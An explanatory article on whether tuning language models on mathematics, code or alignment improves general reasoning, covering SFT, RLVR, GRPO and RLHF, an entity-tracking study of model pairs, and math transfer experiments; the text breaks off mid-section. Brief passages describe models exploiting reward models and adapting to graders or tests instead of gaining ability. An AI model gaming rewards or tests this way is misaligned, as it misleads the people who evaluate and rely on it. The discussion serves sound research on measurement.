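# Does training on math, code or general alignment make language models reason better?

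## How models are tuned for reasoning, and what would count as improvement

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of general text, then tune it on narrower material such as mathematics, computer code, worked solutions and human judgments about which of two answers is better. Some of this tuning is meant to improve a particular skill, as when a company that sells a coding assistant wants a model that codes well. Developers have also hoped that tuning a model on algebra or Python would make it better at working through problems in chemistry, law or planning. Judging whether it does requires knowing what data each kind of tuning uses and what it trains the model to do, and deciding what counts as better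 reasoning.

### Pretraining and continued pretraining

Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its training data and intermediate models along with the finished ones, describes a current example in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team trained its largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. The aim is to give high probability to whichever token really comes next. For a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

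$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after all the tokens before it. A model that gave every true next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. What comes out is a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given an exam question, it may write a solution, or it may write a second exam question, since both follow exam questions on the web.

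Continued pretraining uses the same loss on different text. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively on code and trained it on 500 billion more tokens. Somewhat over half came from mathematical web pages and a fifth from code on GitHub; the rest was scientific papers, mathematical code and ordinary prose. They found the web pages by training a small classifier to recognise mathematical text and running it repeatedly over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, adding to its training examples between rounds. Many developers now call this stage midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that it used hundreds of billions of tokens for several recent coding models, with an emphasis on long texts and on records of models acting as agents, which carry out tasks in many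 steps with tools.

This history makes it hard to isolate the effect of mathematics or code. The base model in a tuning experiment has nearly always been trained on a great deal of both already, and some of that data looked much like later tuning data. The K2 Team's pretraining corpus, for example, includes synthetic mathematical solutions and instruction-following examples. The typical experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more. Only researchers who pretrain their own models can compare models trained with and without mathematics or code.

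### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data come in pairs, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ for the model to reproduce. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(n)}_t \mid x^{(n)}, y^{(n)}_{<t}\big),$$

the pretraining sum again, averaged over the $N$ pairs of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and counting only the tokens of the response. When the purpose is reasoning, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, the response consists of a long written-out chain of thought followed by the final answer.

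People can write these responses, but for mathematics a stronger model usually does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, for instance, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model attempt each problem up to 128 times and kept one correct attempt for a smaller model to copy. Such data are off-policy because the text comes from a source other than the model being trained, and it may contain wording and approaches that this model would rarely produce.

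The loss weights every token of the solution equally, so the decisive substitution counts no more than the "therefore" before it. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Correctness enters only through the choice of data, so a fluent wrong solution that gets past the filter influences the model as much as a right one. The trained model writes like its examples, but it may or may not have learned the method behind them.

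### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning drops the model answer and keeps only a verdict. The model writes its own attempts, or rollouts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Since the model itself has just written the text, the data are on-policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for tuning open models, gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and states the objective as

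$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, and average this over responses the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Some developers now omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves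 it out on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway.

The checkers are simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had the model put each mathematical answer in a box, where a rule could find it and compare it with the known answer. The company ran the model's programs against prepared test cases. *DAPO* simplifies checking further by rewriting the problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the rewritten problem asks for $a+b+c$. None of these checks covers the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right number by a faulty argument earns full reward.

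A verdict on a whole attempt still has to become an adjustment to individual token probabilities, and the most common algorithm for that is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison inside a group. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

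$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth attempts and lowers it for every token in the other two. It reinforces a false start that the model later corrected as much as the step that solved the problem. It also reinforces successes more strongly when they are rare. In a group of 16, the number DeepSeek used, a single correct attempt has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the 15 failures about −0.26.

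If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* discards such problems and keeps sampling until each batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. RLVR therefore depends on problems that the model already solves some of the time, and the model can't learn directly from a problem it never solves, however long training runs. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a group of 16 will contain at least one success a little more than half the time.

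The full GRPO objective also limits how much a single round of updates can change. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for the ratio between the current probability of token $t$ in attempt $i$ and its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ for the same ratio held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\bar\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\big).$$

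GRPO maximises the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts, minus the KL penalty where developers use one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the incentive to raise a good token stops once its probability has grown by a fifth. *DAPO* points out how unevenly this falls. A token at 0.01 can go only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has in effect no ceiling, so unusual moves spread slowly even when they work. (That recipe loosens the upper limit for this reason.)

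### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of what people ask of an assistant has no answer key. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, laid out the procedure that OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, and much later work builds on it. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of many further prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

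$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction that a labeller would choose either response half the time, and a lead of 2 to a prediction of about 88% for the higher-scoring one.

The last step, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense, trains the language model to raise its score from the reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares this objective with that of RLVR, and the two are the same except that RLHF uses $r_\phi(x,y)$ in place of $v(x,y)$. The KL penalty matters more in RLHF because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for its labellers, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point will find responses that score well but that nobody likes. Ouyang and colleagues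 also mixed in some ordinary pretraining to limit the loss of other abilities, which they called an alignment tax. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Together with instruction tuning, which is SFT on many kinds of request, these methods make up alignment tuning, which turns a language model into an assistant.

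Released models mix all of these kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on several thousand conversational examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on reasoning and general material together, and then a second round of reinforcement learning. Preference rewards joined the rule-based ones only for the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. The K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, averaged their parameters into one model and finished with SFT. It is therefore hard to tell what each part of the training contributed by comparing a finished model with its base model. Controlled experiments address this by starting from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and changing one thing.

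### Why mathematics and code

Developers turned to mathematics and code for two reasons. The practical one is that a computer can check the answers cheaply. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, gives this as the reason RLVR suits the two subjects. A developer can collect thousands of problems with known answers and let the model make millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them.

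The other argument is about the steps in math and code. A worked solution sets out intermediate results in order, and a program breaks a task into parts, keeps track of quantities and handles cases separately. A model trained to produce such text might learn to break down a problem, carry a result forward, check it and abandon an approach that fails, whatever the subject. Yu and colleagues wrote that training on long reasoning makes a model internalise how problems are solved instead of relying on surface patterns. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "Bootstrapping Broad LLM Reasoning from Math". Shao and colleagues were more cautious about code, and called the idea that it improves reasoning popular but unverified.

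Reinforcement learning should work well on mathematics because answers are easy to check, but this gives no reason to expect improvement in law or medicine. The case for spillover rests entirely on the claim about shared habits, which could fail in several ways. The habits might come from pretraining and need no further mathematics, or they might stay tied to mathematical wording. They might also transfer but not help, because the model lacks knowledge of the new subject.

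### What a higher score can mean

The basic measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Its companion pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, so it will solve the problem at least once about 96% of the time. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate the figure: draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, compute

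$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ include a correct one, and average over problems. They illustrate the spread of difficulty with three programming tasks that their model solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Given 100 attempts, the first two become near certainties and the third comes out at roughly 39%. Pass@1 is closer to what a user gets. Pass@k presumes that something can pick out the right attempt afterwards, and on a multiple-choice question blind guessing will push it towards 100%. How much it reveals about a model's reasoning is in dispute.

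Suppose a model's pass@1 on a hundred problems rises from 40 to 60 after tuning. The model may now solve kinds of problems that it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts. Or it could already have solved nearly all sixty given enough attempts, and now does so more reliably. Shao and colleagues made this distinction early, separating improvement in a model's "fundamental capabilities" from bringing forward a correct response that was already among its likely outputs. The remaining possibility is that the model has adapted to the test, by learning where the grader looks for the answer, which tricks the problem-setters favour, or, if the training data was contaminated, the problems themselves.

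A single score can reflect a mix of new abilities, greater reliability and adaptation to the test, in unknown proportions. The first two are both improvements, and reliability may matter more to someone who needs one right answer. Adaptation to a test doesn't help outside it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that claimed gains in reasoning should be treated as provisional until the basic controls are in place, and that reports of those gains should include side effects, such as a model becoming less likely to leave a question unanswered.

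A handful of tests recur throughout this literature.

| Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition mathematics |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 15 hard problems a paper, each with a whole-number answer |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming problems with release dates, so that evaluators can pick ones newer than a model's training data |
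| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, in subjects from law to engineering |
| IFEval | Requests with constraints a program can verify, such as a word limit |

Whether a test is in-domain or out-of-domain depends on the training. *Tulu 3* trains on the type of constraints that IFEval tests, so a higher IFEval score is an in-domain gain for its models, even though IFEval seems far from mathematics. Transfer is a gain on out-of-domain tasks that the training caused. It is more impressive when those tasks are further from the training data, but researchers measure that distance very differently. Shao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on English problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted Chinese school mathematics as out-of-domain. Hou and colleagues also trained on mathematics, but their out-of-domain tasks were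 in science, planning and language understanding.

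## One task, three kinds of tuning: tracking what is in the boxes

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, gave the same reasoning test to models with extra training on code, on mathematics and on human preferences. The test measured entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are and what has happened to them as a text goes on. A cook needs it to know that "the batter" in a recipe now contains the eggs. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are far more capable, but the design is still useful because it shows how much a comparison of finished models can establish about their training.

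### The task

The task comes from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). They devised it after finding that models could score well on an older test while ignoring most of the text. The older test described beakers of coloured liquid, and about 63% of the beaker states tested were the same as at the start. Another group had trained a classifier to read the beakers' contents from a model's internal activity, and it got about three quarters of them right. Kim and Schuster found that it got 3% right on the cases that offered no shortcut.

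Their replacement has seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, and up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The model must then state what each box contains. An answer counts only if it names every object in the box and no others. One of the two worked examples that Kim and colleagues put in their prompt has six operations:

| Box | At the start | What happens | At the end |
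|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | car removed, plane put in | plane |
| 1 | cross | nothing | cross |
| 2 | bag, machine | map moved in from Box 6 | bag, machine, map |
| 3 | paper, string | both removed, coat put in | coat |
| 4 | bill | bill removed | nothing |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | nothing | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | map moved out to Box 2 | bottle |

For boxes 1 and 5, a model only has to copy from the opening description. The same was true of 1,303 of the 5,012 boxes in the 2024 test set, so the researchers reported accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting a box. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 29% overall, which would have hidden the gap between its 98% accuracy on untouched boxes and its 0.7% on boxes changed by one operation.

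Guessing also gets some boxes right, because the text mentions only a few objects in connection with any one box. Kim and Schuster's random baseline takes the objects that appear in the same clause as the box and picks between zero and three of them. For Box 0 above, the candidates are the car and the plane. This gets 18% of boxes right after one operation, and about 14% of all boxes affected by any operation. A model can do worse than guessing if it repeats the opening description, which is always wrong after one operation. Llama's accuracy rose to 10.5% after two operations, probably because the second sometimes undoes the first.

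In the 2023 study, OpenAI's GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description, while its GPT-3.5 models did better than guessing. One GPT-3.5 model trained on a lot of code but not on human feedback also outperformed GPT-3. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code was the reason, since writing a correct program requires keeping track of the values of its variables. But OpenAI had disclosed little about the models, and they could have differed in many other ways.

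### Pairs of models

To test the idea, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of open models in which one was documented as being built from the other. Meta made Code Llama by training its general model, Llama 2, further on code. Llemma is Code Llama with further training on mathematics, and Llama 2-Chat is Llama 2 with alignment tuning. The two models in each pair share their architecture, size and original pretraining, so a difference in score should come from the added training. The method is also cheap, because the developers have already paid for the training.

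Every model had to state the contents of the boxes without a chain of thought. The smaller models often skipped boxes or strayed from the required format, so the researchers used a program that allowed only text fitting the pattern "Box 0 contains ..., Box 1 contains ...". Enforcing the format alone raised the overall score of the largest Llama 2 from 55% to 62%.

### What each kind of training did

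The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for boxes affected by at least one operation. Each figure is an average of the results Kim and colleagues published for each number of operations. Random guessing scores 14.1%. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Added training | Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 2 7B → Code Llama | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| | Llama 2 13B → Code Llama | 17.9 | 40.4 |
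| | Llama 2 70B → Code Llama | 49.2 | 59.4 |
| | DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder | 6.5 | 38.4 |
| | Gemma 8B → CodeGemma | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Mathematics | Llama 7B → FLoat | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| | Mistral 7B → OpenMathMistral | 28.0 | 19.7 |
| | Code Llama 7B → Llemma | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| | Code Llama 34B → Llemma | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 7B → DeepSeek-Math | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| Alignment, on a base model | Llama 2 7B → Chat | 5.8 | 24.9 |
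| | Llama 2 13B → Chat | 17.9 | 24.2 |
| | Llama 2 70B → Chat | 49.2 | 53.0 |
| | DeepSeek 7B → Chat | 6.5 | 18.9 |
| | Gemma 8B → Instruct | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| Alignment, on a code model | Code Llama 7B → Instruct | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| | Code Llama 13B → Instruct | 40.4 | 44.2 |
| | Code Llama 34B → Instruct | 45.5 | 49.7 |
| | Code Llama 70B → Instruct | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 7B → Instruct | 38.4 | 33.7 |
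| | CodeGemma 8B → Instruct | 30.2 | 39.4 |

Code helped most in DeepSeek and the 13B Llama 2. In the 70B model, the gain was 5 points on boxes with one operation, 16 on those with three and 19 on those with four, as would be expected if code had improved tracking itself. But the 7B Llama 2 stayed below the random baseline even after the code stage, and Gemma gained mainly on boxes with one or two operations. Kim and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of code both matter, since DeepSeek-Coder had four times as much additional training as the 7B Code Llama.

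Training on math helped little. FLoat is Llama 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. Earlier researchers had reported that it did better than Llama 7B on a simplified version of the boxes task, but on the full version both models did far worse than guessing. OpenMathMistral, which was trained on 1.8 million worked solutions, did worse than its base model except on boxes with seven operations. There were only 29 of those, and it got three more right than the base model. Llemma and DeepSeek-Math improved on their code-trained predecessors by two to five points.

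Alignment tuning improved all five base models but made DeepSeek-Coder worse. Kim and colleagues write in their conclusion that base models consistently benefited, but in their abstract that alignment tuning brought no consistent benefit across model families. The two statements are compatible because the abstract covers base models and code models together.

Averaged over all the touched boxes, five of the six code models also improved with alignment tuning, so "mixed" understates the overall gains. That description is based on how accuracy changed with the number of operations, where the gains were less even. Alignment tuning raised the 13B Code Llama from 61% to 71% on boxes with one operation, but lowered it from 25% to 23% on those with three and from 20% to 17% on those with four. The abstract also omits the smallest Llama 2's 19-point gain from alignment tuning, compared with 5 points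 from code training.

### What else differed within the pairs

The code result is the strongest of the three because it appears in three families of models from different developers. But Code Llama's added training included more than code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that 85% of the data in the main stage was code, and the rest was ordinary language or discussion of code. Meta then trained the models on sequences of 16,384 tokens, four times as long as Llama 2's, and the longer sequences alone might help with a long list of operations. The 70B model was also trained on a trillion tokens in the main stage, compared with 500 billion for the smaller models, so it differs from them in amount of training as well as size.

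DeepSeek's code stage included mathematics. The technical report *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) says that, for the version in the study, this stage used 2 trillion tokens, of which 70% were source code and 7% were natural language related to mathematics. The mathematical share was about 140 billion tokens, slightly more than the 120 billion in the mathematical collection used to train DeepSeek-Math. The mathematics stage that followed also included code, so both DeepSeek comparisons test mixtures of code and mathematics, in different proportions.

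A stricter test of code training would also include a copy of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary prose. Without that comparison, some of the gain attributed to code may have come from additional training of any sort. The mathematics pairs provide some evidence against this, since DeepSeek-Math had that much additional training and gained only three points. But it started from a model that had already improved a great deal, so further gains may have been harder.

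The case against mathematics is much weaker than the case for code. Kim and colleagues point out that OpenMathMistral's dataset is 1.5 gigabytes, by their estimate at most a hundredth the size of Code Llama's. Llemma and DeepSeek-Math trained on far more mathematics, but both had already trained heavily on code. The data format also varied with prior code training, since the models without it learned from questions and answers while the others learned from running text. The study therefore shows that small sets of worked solutions didn't help and that mathematics added little on top of code. It leaves open whether several hundred billion tokens of mathematics could help Llama 2 as much as code did.

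Alignment tuning differed in each model family, with some developers using only supervised examples and others adding reinforcement learning or DPO. Code Llama-Instruct also learned from about 14,000 programming problems with tested solutions, so its alignment stage included more code training. The 70B Instruct model had the best score in the study, 64.9, but Rozière and colleagues built it from a version of Code Llama with additional Python training, while Kim and colleagues compared it with the plain Code Llama. Its gain of five and a half points may come partly from the Python training.

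### Later work on entity tracking

Newer models soon did much better on tasks of this sort. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people standing in a line, had them swap places up to ten times, and asked models which side of one person another was now on. GPT-3.5 fell from 95% correct before any swap to 54% after one, about chance level. GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time after every number of swaps from one to ten, with or without a chain of thought. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B scored 52% without a chain of thought and 84% with one. Kim and colleagues did not allow a chain of thought, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would have done with one.

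A good score on the boxes task also doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows the changes one by one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues, including Kim and Schuster, examined the internal activity of Code Llama 13B just before it answered a question about one box. From this activity, simple classifiers could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Classifiers that had to identify which of all the boxes held each object were less than 30% accurate, against 12% by chance. The model apparently gathers the relevant objects once the box is specified, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

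Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles a removal by marking the object as gone from every box. This causes no errors in the original task, because no object is in two boxes at once. They then tested cases with a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and removed the one in Box 0. Code Llama 13B wrongly left the second pill out of its answer 56% of the time, and the newer Llama 3.1 70B did so 27% of the time. Some of the success that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore come from a shortcut that happened to work on their data. The experiment didn't include Llama 2, so we can't tell from it whether training on code strengthened the shortcut or improved something else.

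The need for code training may depend on the format of the task, since a list of numbered boxes and commands looks a lot like a program. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories, such as one in which a woman tidying her room puts a key in a basket and later moves it to a drawer. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation with the key in the right place than to one with it in the wrong place. People choosing between two such continuations were right 79% of the time, and a model with 410 million parameters, trained mostly on ordinary language, reached that level. The box task had seemed to require 7 to 13 billion parameters and heavy code training.

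But the stories are also an easier test. A model choosing between two continuations has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, while the boxes task requires a complete list of contents. Because the stories changed both the wording and the difficulty, and the small model had seen some code in pretraining, Drożdż and Heilbron leave open whether tracking can develop without any code.

Their results on alignment tuning help explain the large gains among small base models. In OLMo 2, an open family of models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by up to 52 points when the model had to answer a question in words. It brought no improvement when the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78%. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at answering without making them better at tracking. Something similar may have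 happened with the 7B Llama 2, whose accuracy on untouched boxes, which need only copying, rose from 66% to 88% after alignment tuning. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because its copying did not improve but its accuracy after one operation rose from 8% to 27%.

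## Math tuning: copying worked solutions and learning from one's own attempts

The mathematics-trained models in the boxes experiment had all learned from text written by others, either worked solutions or mathematical web pages. None had learned by attempting problems and earning rewards for right answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues argued that learning from rewards carries over to new tasks, whereas copying examples leads models to memorize them. If they were right, copying might explain the disappointing results of math tuning, and mathematics could still be good training for reasoning. But they used synthetic tasks, and their fine-tuned models had no long chains of thought to learn from, as Ren, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). Later researchers repeated the comparison with mathematics problems and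 models that reason at length, and they disagree about the result.

### Five ways to train on mathematics

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared continued pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on questions from across science and engineering, SFT on short solutions, SFT on long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work, and reinforcement learning. They trained the short-solution models themselves and got the others from their developers. A model whose final training stage was fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of math problems could no longer understand other kinds of request, so they also trained the first three kinds of model, and their baselines, on general conversation.

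Training on short math solutions transferred poorly to general reasoning. It raised Mistral 7B's score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its scores on six of eight general reasoning tests. Training on a second set of short solutions, which used code for the calculations, also lowered six of the eight scores. Training on ten million questions and answers from science and engineering left the average score almost unchanged.

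Continued pretraining on mathematics had mixed results. DeepSeek-Math beat its code-trained predecessor on six of the eight tests, by two points on average. Zhou and colleagues emphasise this result, but Rho-Math, the other model trained this way, improved on only four tests and lost more than a point on average.

The models trained on long solutions did better. LIMO is a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on just 817 solved problems. The fine-tuning produced relative gains of 10.2% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and 11.8% on LogiQA, a logic test. LIMO also wrote longer answers outside mathematics, which suggests that it had learned to work things through, or had started to do so more widely. The models trained by reinforcement learning also improved on general reasoning.

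These results differ between short and long reasoning, and both groups include models trained with SFT. But LIMO started from a larger and newer model than Mistral 7B, so the length of the solutions is only one possible reason for its success.

### The same questions, copied and attempted

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with an audit of more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams) and what they called non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. To compare models, they devised a Transferability Index. For a group of $n$ tests, they first calculate the average relative gain,

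$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i}-1\right),$$

where $b_i$ is the score on test $i$ before the training and $a_i$ is the score after it. The index is the gain outside mathematics as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{outside}}}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

A value of 50 means that scores outside math rose half as much, in relative terms, as math scores. A negative value means that scores outside math fell while math scores rose.

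All nine SFT models in the published results had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. The two groups differed less on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index. The abstract's claim that most of the models failed to transfer their gains therefore fits the non-reasoning tasks much better than the other reasoning tasks.

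Seven of the nine SFT models in the audit started from an assistant that had already been through alignment tuning, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from a base model. An assistant has more skill at following instructions to lose than a base model does, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They made one set with the larger model's "thinking" mode on, which produces a long chain of thought, and another with it off. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO.

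| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
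| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. SFT with thinking came close to it on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, but made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. Since both runs trained on the same problems from the same starting point, this comparison is much better evidence for Chu and colleagues' claim than the audit is.

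Some of the SFT losses look too large to be losses of ability. In HaluEval, a model has to tell factual content from invented content, and random guessing should score about 50%. Scores of 2% and 3% suggest that the grading software often failed to find an answer in the model's output. The researchers also used different software for AIME and OlympiadBench, which may help explain why the model's score quadrupled on the first and fell slightly on the second, though both test competition mathematics. The fall on IFEval is harder to dismiss, although a model that starts reasoning aloud when asked for a short email can break a length limit even if it is still able to write a short email.

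### How one planning test produced an index of 741

SFT without thinking, the weaker of the two SFT runs, has the largest Transferability Index in the controlled experiment. Its index on other reasoning is 741.5, about nine times that of reinforcement learning, even though it made the model worse at both coding and medical questions.

The table's scores give relative changes for this run of +23%, +40%, +28% and −19% on the four mathematics tests, an average gain of 18%. On the other reasoning tests, the changes were +14% for GPQA, −21% for LiveCodeBench, +548% for ACPBench and −7% for HeadQA, an average gain of 134%. Dividing 134 by 18 gives about 7.4, or 741 on the index's scale. The index is high because the average gain in mathematics is small and because ACPBench, a planning test, accounts for all of the average gain on the other tests.

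All three runs raised that planning score from 10.7% to between 65% and 70%. The test is multiple choice, and blind guessing would beat 10.7% with any number of options up to nine. The base model was probably failing to give its answer in a readable form, so any training that fixed this would have raised the score enormously. Leaving ACPBench out changes the result:

| Run | Index on other reasoning, as published in 2025 | Recomputed from the scores | Recomputed without ACPBench | Index on non-reasoning |
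|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 | −41.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 | −250.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Two of the published values don't match the scores. With the correct arithmetic, SFT with thinking is slightly ahead of reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but it falls to about zero without the planning test. The 2025 version also reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on these four tests, but the scores average 51.0.

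The index can also be misleading when scores fall. SFT without thinking did less damage to non-reasoning tasks than SFT with thinking, with an average score of 29.0 against 21.1. Yet its index is six times worse (−250 against −41), because the index divides the losses by a smaller gain in mathematics. The individual scores still favour reinforcement learning, so the experiment's main finding holds, but the index is a poor guide to how much any one method transfers.

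### Longer training on better solutions

The SFT runs went through their data only one and a half times. Ren and colleagues suspected that this was too little for long chains of thought, which are much harder to fit than short answers. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 math problems, using long solutions also generated by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues. The model improved at math and got slightly better or worse at other tasks.

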